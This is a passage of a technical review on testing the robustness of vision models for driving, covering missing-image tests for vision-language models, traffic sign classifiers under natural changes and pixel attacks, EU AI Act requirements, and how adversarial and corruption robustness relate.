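| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
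| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Four of the models did about as well with a black image as with the original, while the other three did much worse. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL scored well below chance, perhaps because they often declined to choose, which is sensible when the image is black. With the original images, the larger Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o were only a point apart, so ordinary accuracy could not distinguish a model that relied on the pictures from one that apparently did not. People answered 93.3% of these questions correctly, so the pictures contained the answers.

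The behaviour questions are less informative because GPT-4o got 25.5% of them right with the original images. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

### Removing the image as a behavioural test

Removing the image is a directional test. Accuracy should fall to roughly the level achievable from the question text alone, and ideally the model should report that it cannot see the image. An invariance test with fog cannot replace this, because a model that never uses the image gives the same answer with and without fog, just as a model that recognises a car through the fog does. A model that ignores the image would also withstand a pixel attack.

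The result needs a baseline. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them:

$$M = \frac{A_{\text{no image}}}{A_{\text{image}}}.$$

Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six general and medical benchmarks when they were given no images. But lucky guesses inflate this ratio. A model that answers 60% of three-option questions correctly with images, and guesses at random without them, would still keep about 56% of its accuracy (0.33/0.60). A tester should also report the accuracy of random guessing and of always choosing the most common answer.

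A model may get different questions right in the two runs, so equal accuracy does not prove that the image had no effect. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal any such differences.

How the tester removes the image also matters. A model might recognise a black picture as a camera fault. Asadi and colleagues instead left the image out without mentioning it, and the models confidently described the absent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess.

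Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mentioned the damage in the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. Some models began to reply that they could not tell how an object was moving because the camera had failed. Multiple-choice scoring counts that reply as a mistake, although it may be the safest answer.

### Why ordinary scores miss the fault

Unbalanced questions are one reason models can score well without seeing the image. In the original DriveLM data, "going straight" is the right answer to about 79% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement, so a model can get that score by always choosing it. DriveBench is better balanced, but many of its questions name the camera and give the object's position in the picture. Xie and colleagues found that models could use these details to guess how the object was moving.

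Scores for planned paths can also fail to reveal that a model makes little use of the camera image. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a model that plans a car's path, with the camera image removed but the car's movements over the previous three seconds still provided. On recorded drives, the average distance between the planned path and the car's actual path rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. A car's recent motion is usually a good guide to where it will be a few seconds later, so a model can score well on this measure without seeing the road.

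In simulated dangerous scenarios, where the model's choices affected what happened next, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one scenario, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image and kept going when it did not. But the model crashed in 77% of the scenarios with the image and 79% without it, so it had little room to get worse. Shrinking the image by 90% and enlarging it again lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing it did, so the model was evidently using the image and was misled by the degraded version.

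### A search for failures inside the cabin

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in two BMW prototypes and three other models. The images show the car's cabin, not the road. Such a system might detect that the driver is holding a phone or that a loose suitcase is on the back seat.

Their tool, ISU-Test, describes each scene with a list of features, such as the driver's build, expression and seat belt, the direction of a child seat, the luggage and the lighting. Graphics software then draws the scene from 3D models. This solves the oracle problem for simple questions, because the tester chose the features and so knows the answers. The search works as follows:

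1. Draw a set of scenes with random features.
2. Ask the model about 12 of the features in each scene and score its answers.
3. Keep the scenes that scored badly and those that differ most from earlier ones.
4. Make new scenes by changing single features or mixing two scenes, and correct impossible combinations, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place.
5. Repeat until the time runs out.

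A perfect score is 1. A mistake about any of eight features, such as the seat belt or the child seat, costs 0.10, and a mistake about any of the other four, such as the driver's expression, costs 0.05. The main rule counts any mistake as a failure. Sorokin and colleagues also report looser rules, and at a threshold of 0.8 the model has to lose about a fifth of the marks to fail:

| Model | Any mistake, search | Any mistake, random scenes | Threshold 0.8, search | Threshold 0.8, random scenes |
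|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest failure rate of the first four models under the strict rule and the lowest under the looser rule for searched scenes. Its most common mistake was describing a happy driver as serious, which carries only a small penalty. The other three models most often got the direction of the child seat wrong, which matters more for safety.

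The search keeps returning to scenes like those that have already failed, so its error rates don't measure how often errors would occur in use. The rates for random scenes are closer to an average, but real cabins do not contain phones, suitcases and child seats in random combinations.

To check the drawings, Sorokin and colleagues recreated 53 scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. The lighter BMW prototype was right about both versions or wrong about both in 89% of the comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of its answers were probably right. A system that was right 95% of the time on each version, with unrelated mistakes on the two, would still get matching results about 90% of the time. A more useful figure would be the share of mistakes on drawn scenes that also occurred in the real car.

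The results come from one model of car and do not show how well any of these systems recognises pedestrians, signs or traffic. The same kind of search could work on rendered road scenes, but that would need a separate experiment.

### Deciding whether a free-text answer is right

Sorokin and colleagues also asked GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and MoonDream2 to describe each scene in free text. The tool scored each description by its similarity to a reference that a program wrote from the scene's features. The failure rate depended mainly on the similarity threshold. For GPT-5-Chat, the search produced failures in 99.7% of tests at a threshold of 0.8, 36.3% at 0.6 and 3.5% at 0.5. The paper is also unclear about what counts as a failure, because its method section requires low scores on four similarity measures, while its experiments apply a threshold of 0.65 to a single score.

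One failing description scored 0.56. Sorokin and colleagues write that it omits the driver's gender and the state of the seat belt, but the description says the driver is buckled in, which shows that people can miss such details even when checking a short text.

Similarity is a poor oracle because one word can reverse an answer's meaning. "The driver is not wearing a seat belt" differs from its opposite by only the word "not". *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people and models on driving scenes, found that similarity scores could not separate contradictory answers from answers to different questions. It instead used a language model to check first whether two answers are about the same thing and then whether they agree.

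Language models used as judges also make mistakes. In one DriveBench scene with water on the lens, the important objects included a cyclist and a red light. Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians, an answer that would suit almost any street. GPT-3.5 gave it 60 out of 100, including 25 for clarity and grammar. In another case, GPT-3.5 gave a single answer 86 when it had only the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

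*Beyond Case Law* (2026) examined such mistakes in judging answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It tended to accept generic answers that lacked a necessary detail and to reject answers that gave more detail than a short reference. If a judge grading driving answers did the same, it might reject an answer for correctly mentioning a cyclist whom the reference leaves out.

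Judges can do better with a narrower task. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the judge, DeepSeek-V3, only had to decide whether an answer gave the same cause, road users and timing as the reference. On 100 sampled answers, it agreed almost perfectly with people, with a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

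Even a perfect judge that compares answers with a reference cannot detect whether the model used the image, because a lucky guess also matches the reference. The judge in *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) also receives the image and is instructed to reject any answer that the image clearly does not support. This catches invented objects but not correct guesses, so the tester still needs a second run without images.

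### Newer models

The models tested in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can still be far behind people on ordinary driving questions. In *WaymoQA* (2025), GPT-5.2 answered 67.4% of the questions about images correctly, while human experts answered 96.1% correctly.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of up to about 10 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-1.5. The images were damaged with glare, fog, motion blur or an obstruction on the lens. This damage changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points on questions from French driving-theory tests. On questions about finding, counting and comparing objects, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and Gemma4-E4B's from 38.0% to 29.8%. These models therefore use the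 image for some questions, which a test with only theory questions could have missed.

Their confidence was less reliable. *Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the object questions, it rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points under glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% under glare, even though it was wrong more often under glare, so a car could not use that confidence as a signal to slow down.

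Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six small open models, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that they still gave confident driving advice without an image. When the researchers added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, the models changed their answers in 29% of cases on average. Some answers should stay the same in fog, so this figure is not a success rate. Their test of negated questions is easier to interpret because it uses a metamorphic relation in which "Should the driver stop?" and "Should the driver not stop?" must get opposite answers. On negated questions about bad weather, five of the models got 37 to 52% right and Qwen2.5-VL got 73%, while guessing would give 50%.

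The strongest general-purpose models can now use camera images well enough to steer a car slowly. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them by having each drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked with cones. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not get past the first corner. Astra could hardly have followed the cones without using the images. But each model had only one session of up to three attempts, and none was tested with a failed camera. No published missing-image test on road scenes appears to cover models this strong, so it is unclear whether they would stop if the picture went black.

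## Traffic signs under natural changes and under pixel attacks

Most of the tests described so far altered images in ways that could happen on the road, but did not also attack the same networks. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tested two traffic sign classifiers in both ways. Three of the five researchers work for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, this was the office's first study of how far testers can check the reliability of AI systems in different environmental conditions.

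Traffic signs suit this comparison because each has one correct label, so a tester does not have to decide how large an error counts as a failure, as they would for a steering angle. The label also stays correct as long as the sign is readable.

### Two networks and four families of change

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of 43 kinds of sign. Many are small, and some are only 25 pixels high.

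The larger of the two networks, Inception-v3, had learned to classify everyday photographs before Berghoff and colleagues retrained it on signs. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and labels 99.0% of the test images correctly. The smaller network, a reduced version of the same design, learned only from signs. It takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has an accuracy of 97.4%.

The tests cover four families of change:

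| Family | Changes | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise | flaws in capturing or processing the image |
| Pixel changes | a few pixels by any amount (L0), or every pixel by a small amount (L-infinity) | any pattern within a perturbation budget |
| Geometric changes | rotation, shift, scaling, shear, blur, sharpening, mirroring | the position of the sign, or camera faults |
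| Colour changes | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, greyscale, colour depth | lighting, or colour processing |

Mirroring can change the correct answer, since a "keep left" sign becomes a "keep right" sign. The researchers therefore mirrored only signs whose meaning stays the same.

The researchers trained both networks on some of these changes. They randomly cropped the training images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees, slightly altered their colours and converted about one in ten to greyscale. High scores for rotation and colour are therefore partly a result of this training. The training included no added noise or pixel attacks.

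### A strict score for both kinds of change

Let $D_{\text{ok}}$ be the test images that a network $f$ labels correctly before any change, and let $C$ be all the allowed changes of one kind, such as every rotation up to 15 degrees. The *robustness score* is

$$R_C = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{ok}} : f(c(x)) = y \text{ for every } c \in C\}\big|}{|D_{\text{ok}}|}.$$

An image counts as robust only if the test finds no allowed change that makes the network misclassify it. This worst-case measure from the first section is used for both natural changes and pixel attacks, so a difference between the two scores cannot come from comparing an average with a worst case.

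The score leaves out images that the network got wrong before the change. Multiplying the score by the accuracy gives the share of all test images on which the network withstands the change. For a network with 97.4% accuracy and a score of 53.5%, that share is about 52%.

Because the score comes from a search, the true worst case may be lower. This is a small problem for rotation, where a tester can try an angle every tenth of a degree. It is a bigger problem for noise, because nobody can try every possible pattern and the score will tend to fall as the tester tries more. Berghoff and colleagues accept that testing cannot give an absolute guarantee, but point out that more testing can raise confidence.

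The exact limits, such as the largest change allowed per pixel, are in a separate technical report, *Reliability Assessment of Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2020), rather than in the paper. Because a wider limit can only lower a worst-case score or leave it unchanged, the percentages are best used to compare changes and networks within this study, not with attacks in other studies.

### The more accurate network does worse under one attack

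| Change | Smaller network (97.4% accurate) | Larger network (99.0% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A few pixels by any amount (L0) | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Every pixel by a small amount (L-infinity) | 53.5% | 2.1% |

The larger network has the higher accuracy and does better in each of the first five rows, so a developer who saw only those results would choose it. But under the L-infinity budget, it withstood the search on only about 260 of the roughly 12,500 images it had labelled correctly, while the smaller network withstood it on more than half of those it had labelled correctly. Two networks are too few to explain why the natural and attack scores diverge, which the next section discusses.

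The L0 row shows that resistance to pixel attacks also depends on the type of attack. The larger network is almost unaffected when the search may alter only a few pixels, while the smaller one fails on more than a third of the images. Image size may partly explain this, since ten pixels make up about 1% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.01% of a 299 by 299 one. A larger image helps an L-infinity search, however, because there are more values to alter and many tiny changes can add up. Berghoff and colleagues attribute some of the differences to image size and network design, though they also write that their tests took image size into account.

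Gaussian noise and an L-infinity attack both alter nearly every pixel, but the larger network scored 98.8% under the noise and 2.1% under the attack. The comparison is not exact, since the changes may differ in size, but much of the gap is probably because the noise is random and the attack is chosen. Some random pixel changes push the network towards the wrong answer and others push it away, so their effects mostly cancel. An attack can use a pattern in which nearly all the changes push towards the wrong answer.

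### Uneven light and stickers

The brightness test in the table lightens or darkens the whole image equally. Real light often falls unevenly, for example when a tree shades half a sign. Berghoff and colleagues therefore added a test that can lighten some parts of the image and darken others, and another that places a single sticker on the sign and varies its position, size and angle:

| Change | Smaller network | Larger network |
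|---|---|---|
| Even brightness | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Uneven brightness | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |

Some fall was to be expected for uneven brightness. Even brightness is the special case in which every part changes by the same amount, so the new test allows everything the old one did and more. For any two sets of changes,

$$C \subseteq C' \;\Rightarrow\; R_{C'} \le R_C.$$

The size of the fall is still informative, because testing only uniform changes in brightness would have suggested that both networks cope well with changes in light. How much of the fall would matter on the road depends on how finely the brightness may vary across the image. If the test could set the brightness of each tiny area separately, it would be close to a pixel attack, and a failure would no longer be good evidence about shadows, which have fairly simple shapes.

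The sticker scores mean that the search found at least one harmful sticker for about 70% of signs, not that the networks misread about 70% of signs with stickers. Estimating the danger from ordinary stickers, as with mud, would also require the average failure rate. The effect of stickers on real signs may also depend on distance and viewing angle.

A sticker can also hide the part of a sign that a person needs, such as the first digit on an 80 km/h sign, and a wrong answer may then be excusable. Berghoff and colleagues included example images so that readers can judge the changes, but did not measure how well people read the altered signs. Human limits like those of Hu and colleagues would make the lowest scores easier to interpret.

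*SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness* (Awan, 2026) describes AdvWT, a tool that generates realistic wear on traffic signs to mislead recognition systems. Because AdvWT searches for wear that causes mistakes, its results are better evidence that harmful wear is possible than of how often it occurs.

### Two changes at once

A sign on a real road may be tilted, blurred and badly lit at the same time. Berghoff and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of changes, and most pairs gave lower scores than either change alone:

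| Pair | First change alone | Second change alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift and scaling | 94.7% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Rotation and blur | 96.1% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

A combined test can give a lower score than either separate test even if the two changes don't interact, because images that fail under a shift or under scaling alone also fail the combined test. For the first pair, this cannot explain the whole drop. At most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of images fail under one of the changes alone, but 14.5% fail when the test can use both. So at least 2.2% of images pass every shift and every change of scale tested separately, and fail only under a combination.

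The second pair gives no such proof. Up to 7.0% of images fail under rotation or blur alone, and only 6.5% fail when the two are combined, so every image that fails under the combination could be one that already fails under rotation or blur alone.

These calculations assume that the three scores for each pair come from the same network and limits, which is likely but not certain. The scaling score of 93.0% matches neither network's score in the main results (89.0% and 96.9%). The rotation score does not match either network's result, and the paper does not explain these differences.

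### Predicting larger combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly as more kinds of change are added. Three kinds of change, each either absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 possible settings. One setting has no change, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. A fourth kind raises the total to 1,296, and a tester has to run the whole image set through the network for each setting.

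Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, reduce this work by testing the simple combinations and predicting the rest:

1. The tester chooses the kinds of change and their strengths.
2. The tool, TestifAI, runs every setting with one or two changes and records whether the network labels each image correctly. It works in batches of 100 images and stops early once the result settles.
3. It uses these results to train a *random forest*, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learns to estimate how likely the network is to be right at given strengths.
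4. The forest then estimates the scores for settings with three or more changes. The tester can ask for a single setting or for an average over many, such as all those with strong blur and weak darkening.

Arif and colleagues use a forest because real changes often interact. For example, a blurred sign may be readable in daylight but not in the dark. If changes acted independently, multiplying the network's accuracies under each change would be enough. A network that gets 90% of images right under one change, 80% under a second and 70% under a third would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right under all three.

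TestifAI was tried on five tasks, one of which used a GTSRB network with 97.6% accuracy. A full test of this network under darkening, video transmission errors and blur would have required classifying about 2.7 million images. TestifAI needed about 458,000, or 83% fewer. Another task used a road-scene object detector and some of DeepTest's image changes.

Across all five tasks, more than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the measured score. This is accurate enough to find weak regions, but too rough to check a requirement such as 99% accuracy. Traffic signs were one of the two tasks with larger and more variable errors. In the region where all three changes were strong, the average error was as high as 10.9 points, depending on the task. The forest's training data included no examples from that region. Arif and colleagues found that adding some measured three-way combinations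 improved the predictions, so a developer could use part of the saved testing effort to measure some.

Each TestifAI score is the network's accuracy when every image receives the same changes at the same strengths, whereas Berghoff and colleagues report worst-case scores. Suppose a network gets 90% of images right at each of two settings. The share it gets right at both settings is 90% if it fails on the same images each time, but only 80% if it fails on entirely different ones. The lowest score at any setting is therefore only an upper limit on the share of images the network gets right at every setting.

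Strong combinations may also make a sign unreadable. Arif and colleagues suggest filtering them with an automatic measure of image quality. In one of their examples, however, two images had the same quality score and only one was still recognisable, so someone still has to look at the images and decide which combinations are fair.

TestifAI needs changes that come in a few meaningful strengths, such as weak, medium and strong blur. Arif and colleagues state that it does not apply to standard pixel attacks that follow the network's gradients, because these have no such scale. A developer who uses TestifAI still has to run a separate adversarial evaluation.

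### How far the sign results reach

Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with very limited resources, used only one set of images, and expect the networks in commercial cars to be more robust on average. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, found that the networks researchers usually attack in sign experiments are much easier to fool than general-purpose designs. Results from one or two networks are therefore a poor guide to sign recognition in general, but the sharp contrast between the two networks here shows that scoring well under natural changes does not guarantee resistance to attack.

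The score also weights every mistake equally, so misreading a 70 km/h limit as 80 counts as much as misreading a stop sign as a priority-road sign, which is far more dangerous. A car maker would need a separate score for the dangerous confusions.

Berghoff and colleagues write that their tests mainly cover natural, random changes and cover targeted attacks only to a limited extent. They expect specialised attacks to lower the pixel-test scores further, and they consider weakness to such attacks much harder to repair than weakness to some natural changes. They also note that attacks differ greatly in the effort they take, so not all are realistic. For instance, altering every pixel by a chosen amount normally requires access to the image inside the car, while anyone can put a sticker on a sign.

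Natural failures are often easier to act on than failures caused by pixel attacks, because they give developers a better idea of which photographs to collect. When the researchers examined the smaller network's failures on priority-road signs, they found groups of images with direct sunlight, very low brightness, partial occlusion or a background similar to the sign. A developer could respond by, for example, collecting more images of signs in direct sunlight.

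Another response is to let the system reject images it is likely to misread, which Berghoff and colleagues suggest for conditions in which nobody can verify the network. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that detectors built to reject damaged sign images catch many errors but also discard good images. A tester should therefore report both how many errors the system avoids and how many good images it rejects.

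BSI continued this work in 2022 by starting a project on general requirements and test methods for AI in vehicles, covering both attacks and difficult driving conditions. BSI describes the project as a first step towards a technical guideline. GlobalAutoRegs' *Federal Office for Information Security* lists a BSI guideline from January 2025 on deriving and testing AI security requirements for vehicles.

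### Robustness and cybersecurity in EU law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while its cybersecurity provisions cover attempts by people to change how the system behaves, including through adversarial examples. Researchers usually call both properties robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes a common division in the literature between natural and adversarial robustness.

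Under the Act's division, the sign networks' rotation and brightness scores would be evidence about robustness, and their L-infinity score would be evidence about cybersecurity. The sticker score belongs partly to each, because a sticker is a fault in the surroundings if someone put it on the sign for fun, but an attack if they searched for the position that fools the network.

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Act leaves most requirements for these products to those laws. However, when the European Commission adopts new rules under them for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Article 15 therefore affects a car maker's sign classifier only through the vehicle rules.

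If those rules only repeated Article 15, they would not help testers much. Tamponi and colleagues criticise its robustness provisions as vague because they contain no metrics or thresholds. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, but the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by 2025 gives only a general overview of how to assess neural networks. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no sign classifier could do because enough mud makes any sign unreadable.

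Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and more specific ones for each field. They argue that a usable requirement must specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. For traffic signs, such a standard could set the range of tilts and the largest sticker, and specify whether a network must pass on average or in the worst case. Under a worst-case rule, the pass mark for stickers would matter a great deal, because the BSI study found a harmful sticker for about two-thirds or more of the signs with both networks.

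## Whether resistance to attacks predicts resistance to weather and noise

The larger sign network in the BSI study withstood random noise on almost every sign, but a pixel attack on almost none. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer a single explanation for such results. They argue that a network that makes even rare errors on noisy copies of an image will usually also make an error on some image very close to the original, which an attack can find. If they are right, resistance to attacks and resistance to ordinary image damage should improve together. Later studies support this for random noise, but much less for fog.

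### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve of width σ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is about 25 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and a noisy copy is another point nearby. The *decision boundary* separates the points that the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Suppose this boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the image. Let $w$ be the direction straight towards it, with length 1, and let $z$ be a list of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. The noisy copy $x + \sigma z$ crosses the boundary when $\sigma\, w\cdot z > d$. Because $w$ has length 1, $w \cdot z$ is itself a standard normal number. The error rate μ is therefore

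$$\mu = \Pr(\sigma\, w\cdot z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $t$. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, and with σ = 0.1 the boundary is about 0.23 away.

This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does, and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise has a length of about 0.1 × 388, or 39. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 167 times as far from the original image as the nearest error is.

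Noise this long rarely crosses such a close boundary because it spreads over all 150,528 directions, and its component toward the boundary is typically only about 0.1. An attack moves the image entirely in that direction. If every pixel value mattered equally, the attack would need to change each one by only about 0.15 of a level. Image files store whole levels, but changing about 15% of the values by one level each would have the same effect.

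A random test can therefore pass easily while an attack succeeds. Someone who tries 20 noisy copies of this image has an 82% chance of seeing no error. If the error rate were 10,000 times lower, at one in a million, 1,000 noisy copies would almost certainly all pass, but the boundary would be only twice as far away, at 0.48.

### Where the boundary is not flat

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on real networks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with a standard gradient attack. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the prediction.

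The formula can still be very inaccurate for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.25 away, and an attack found one at 0.19. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an error 0.024 away.

If the decision boundary is curved, resistance to attacks may not predict resistance to noise. A thin region of errors may reach almost to the image, so a small attack can succeed, but fill so little of the surrounding space that noise rarely lands in it. The boundary may also surround the image at a distance of 30. No attack shorter than 30 could then cause an error, but noise of length 39 nearly always would.

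Ford and colleagues describe a network for reading handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but did badly in noise. Its developers used *adversarial training*, in which they attack the training images at every step and train the network on the altered versions. The network had apparently learned to treat each pixel as black or white, which cancels small changes. In Gaussian noise it read 78% of digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, the figures were 28% and 81%.

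A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network errs on a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. In the example, that distance is again 0.23. However, this is the distance from a noisy copy, so the theorem does not guarantee an error that close to the original photograph.

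The link also gives developers an easy way to check a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect, although the digit network did become more resistant to small attacks without such an improvement.

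There is some evidence that closeness to a boundary also matters for natural changes. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) measured *neighbour accuracy*, the share of an image's natural variants, including the original, that a network gets right. If the network is right about the original and four of five rotated copies, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Images with low neighbour accuracy tended to lie near the boundaries between classes. However, they measured closeness in the network's internal features, so it is not the same distance as in the formula.

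### How corruption benchmarks work

Most evidence on natural changes comes from *corruption benchmarks*, which apply a fixed list of simulated faults and weather to a standard set of test images. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an older one. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. Its *corruption error* is

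$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

A lower mCE may only mean that a network is more accurate in general. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and its mCE is 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105, so corruption added slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's.

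Small technical choices can also change the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich published their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained with Gaussian noise on images with the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A car maker should therefore compress its test images the same way the car's cameras do.

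Researchers have since built corruption benchmarks for driving. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) lists three (KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C) from a study of 27 kinds of corruption in 3D object detection. The paper excludes adversarial changes on the grounds that they are fundamentally different, which is nearly the opposite of Ford and colleagues' view.

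### Why training against attacks can make fog worse

Adversarial training is a direct way to test whether the two kinds of resistance go together. Ford and colleagues found that it improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, investigated why. They compared networks with four kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy except in the last row, and each corruption figure is an average over five strengths:

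| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | With Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | 98 | 64 |

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by *frequency*. Any image can be described as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that fades towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and lower contrast mainly change the low frequencies. Adversarial training and training with noise seem to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This helps when noise or blur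 damages the detail, but hurts when fog weakens the broad patterns.

Two further experiments by Yin and colleagues support this. In the first, they added waves of a single frequency to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, while the other two networks resisted high frequencies much better but were worse than the ordinary one at the very lowest. In the second, they trained a network with a filter in front of it that removes fine detail. This network showed a similar trade-off without any adversarial training. Its accuracy was 88% under glass blur, compared with 57% for the ordinary network, but 82% in fog, compared with 90%.

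But frequency is not a complete explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the strongest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image changes, did much better in fog, even without its brightness and contrast changes, which Yin and colleagues had removed to keep the comparison fair.

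Adversarial training does clearer harm in fog than under contrast changes. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 percentage points, so roughly half of the 17-point loss in fog may be a general loss of accuracy. In the strongest fog, Ford and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 77% to 44%. For contrast, the 5-point loss in the table is smaller than the loss on clean images, but it would be 15 points using the 92% that Ford and colleagues measured for the ordinary network. The size of the contrast loss therefore depends on the network used for comparison.

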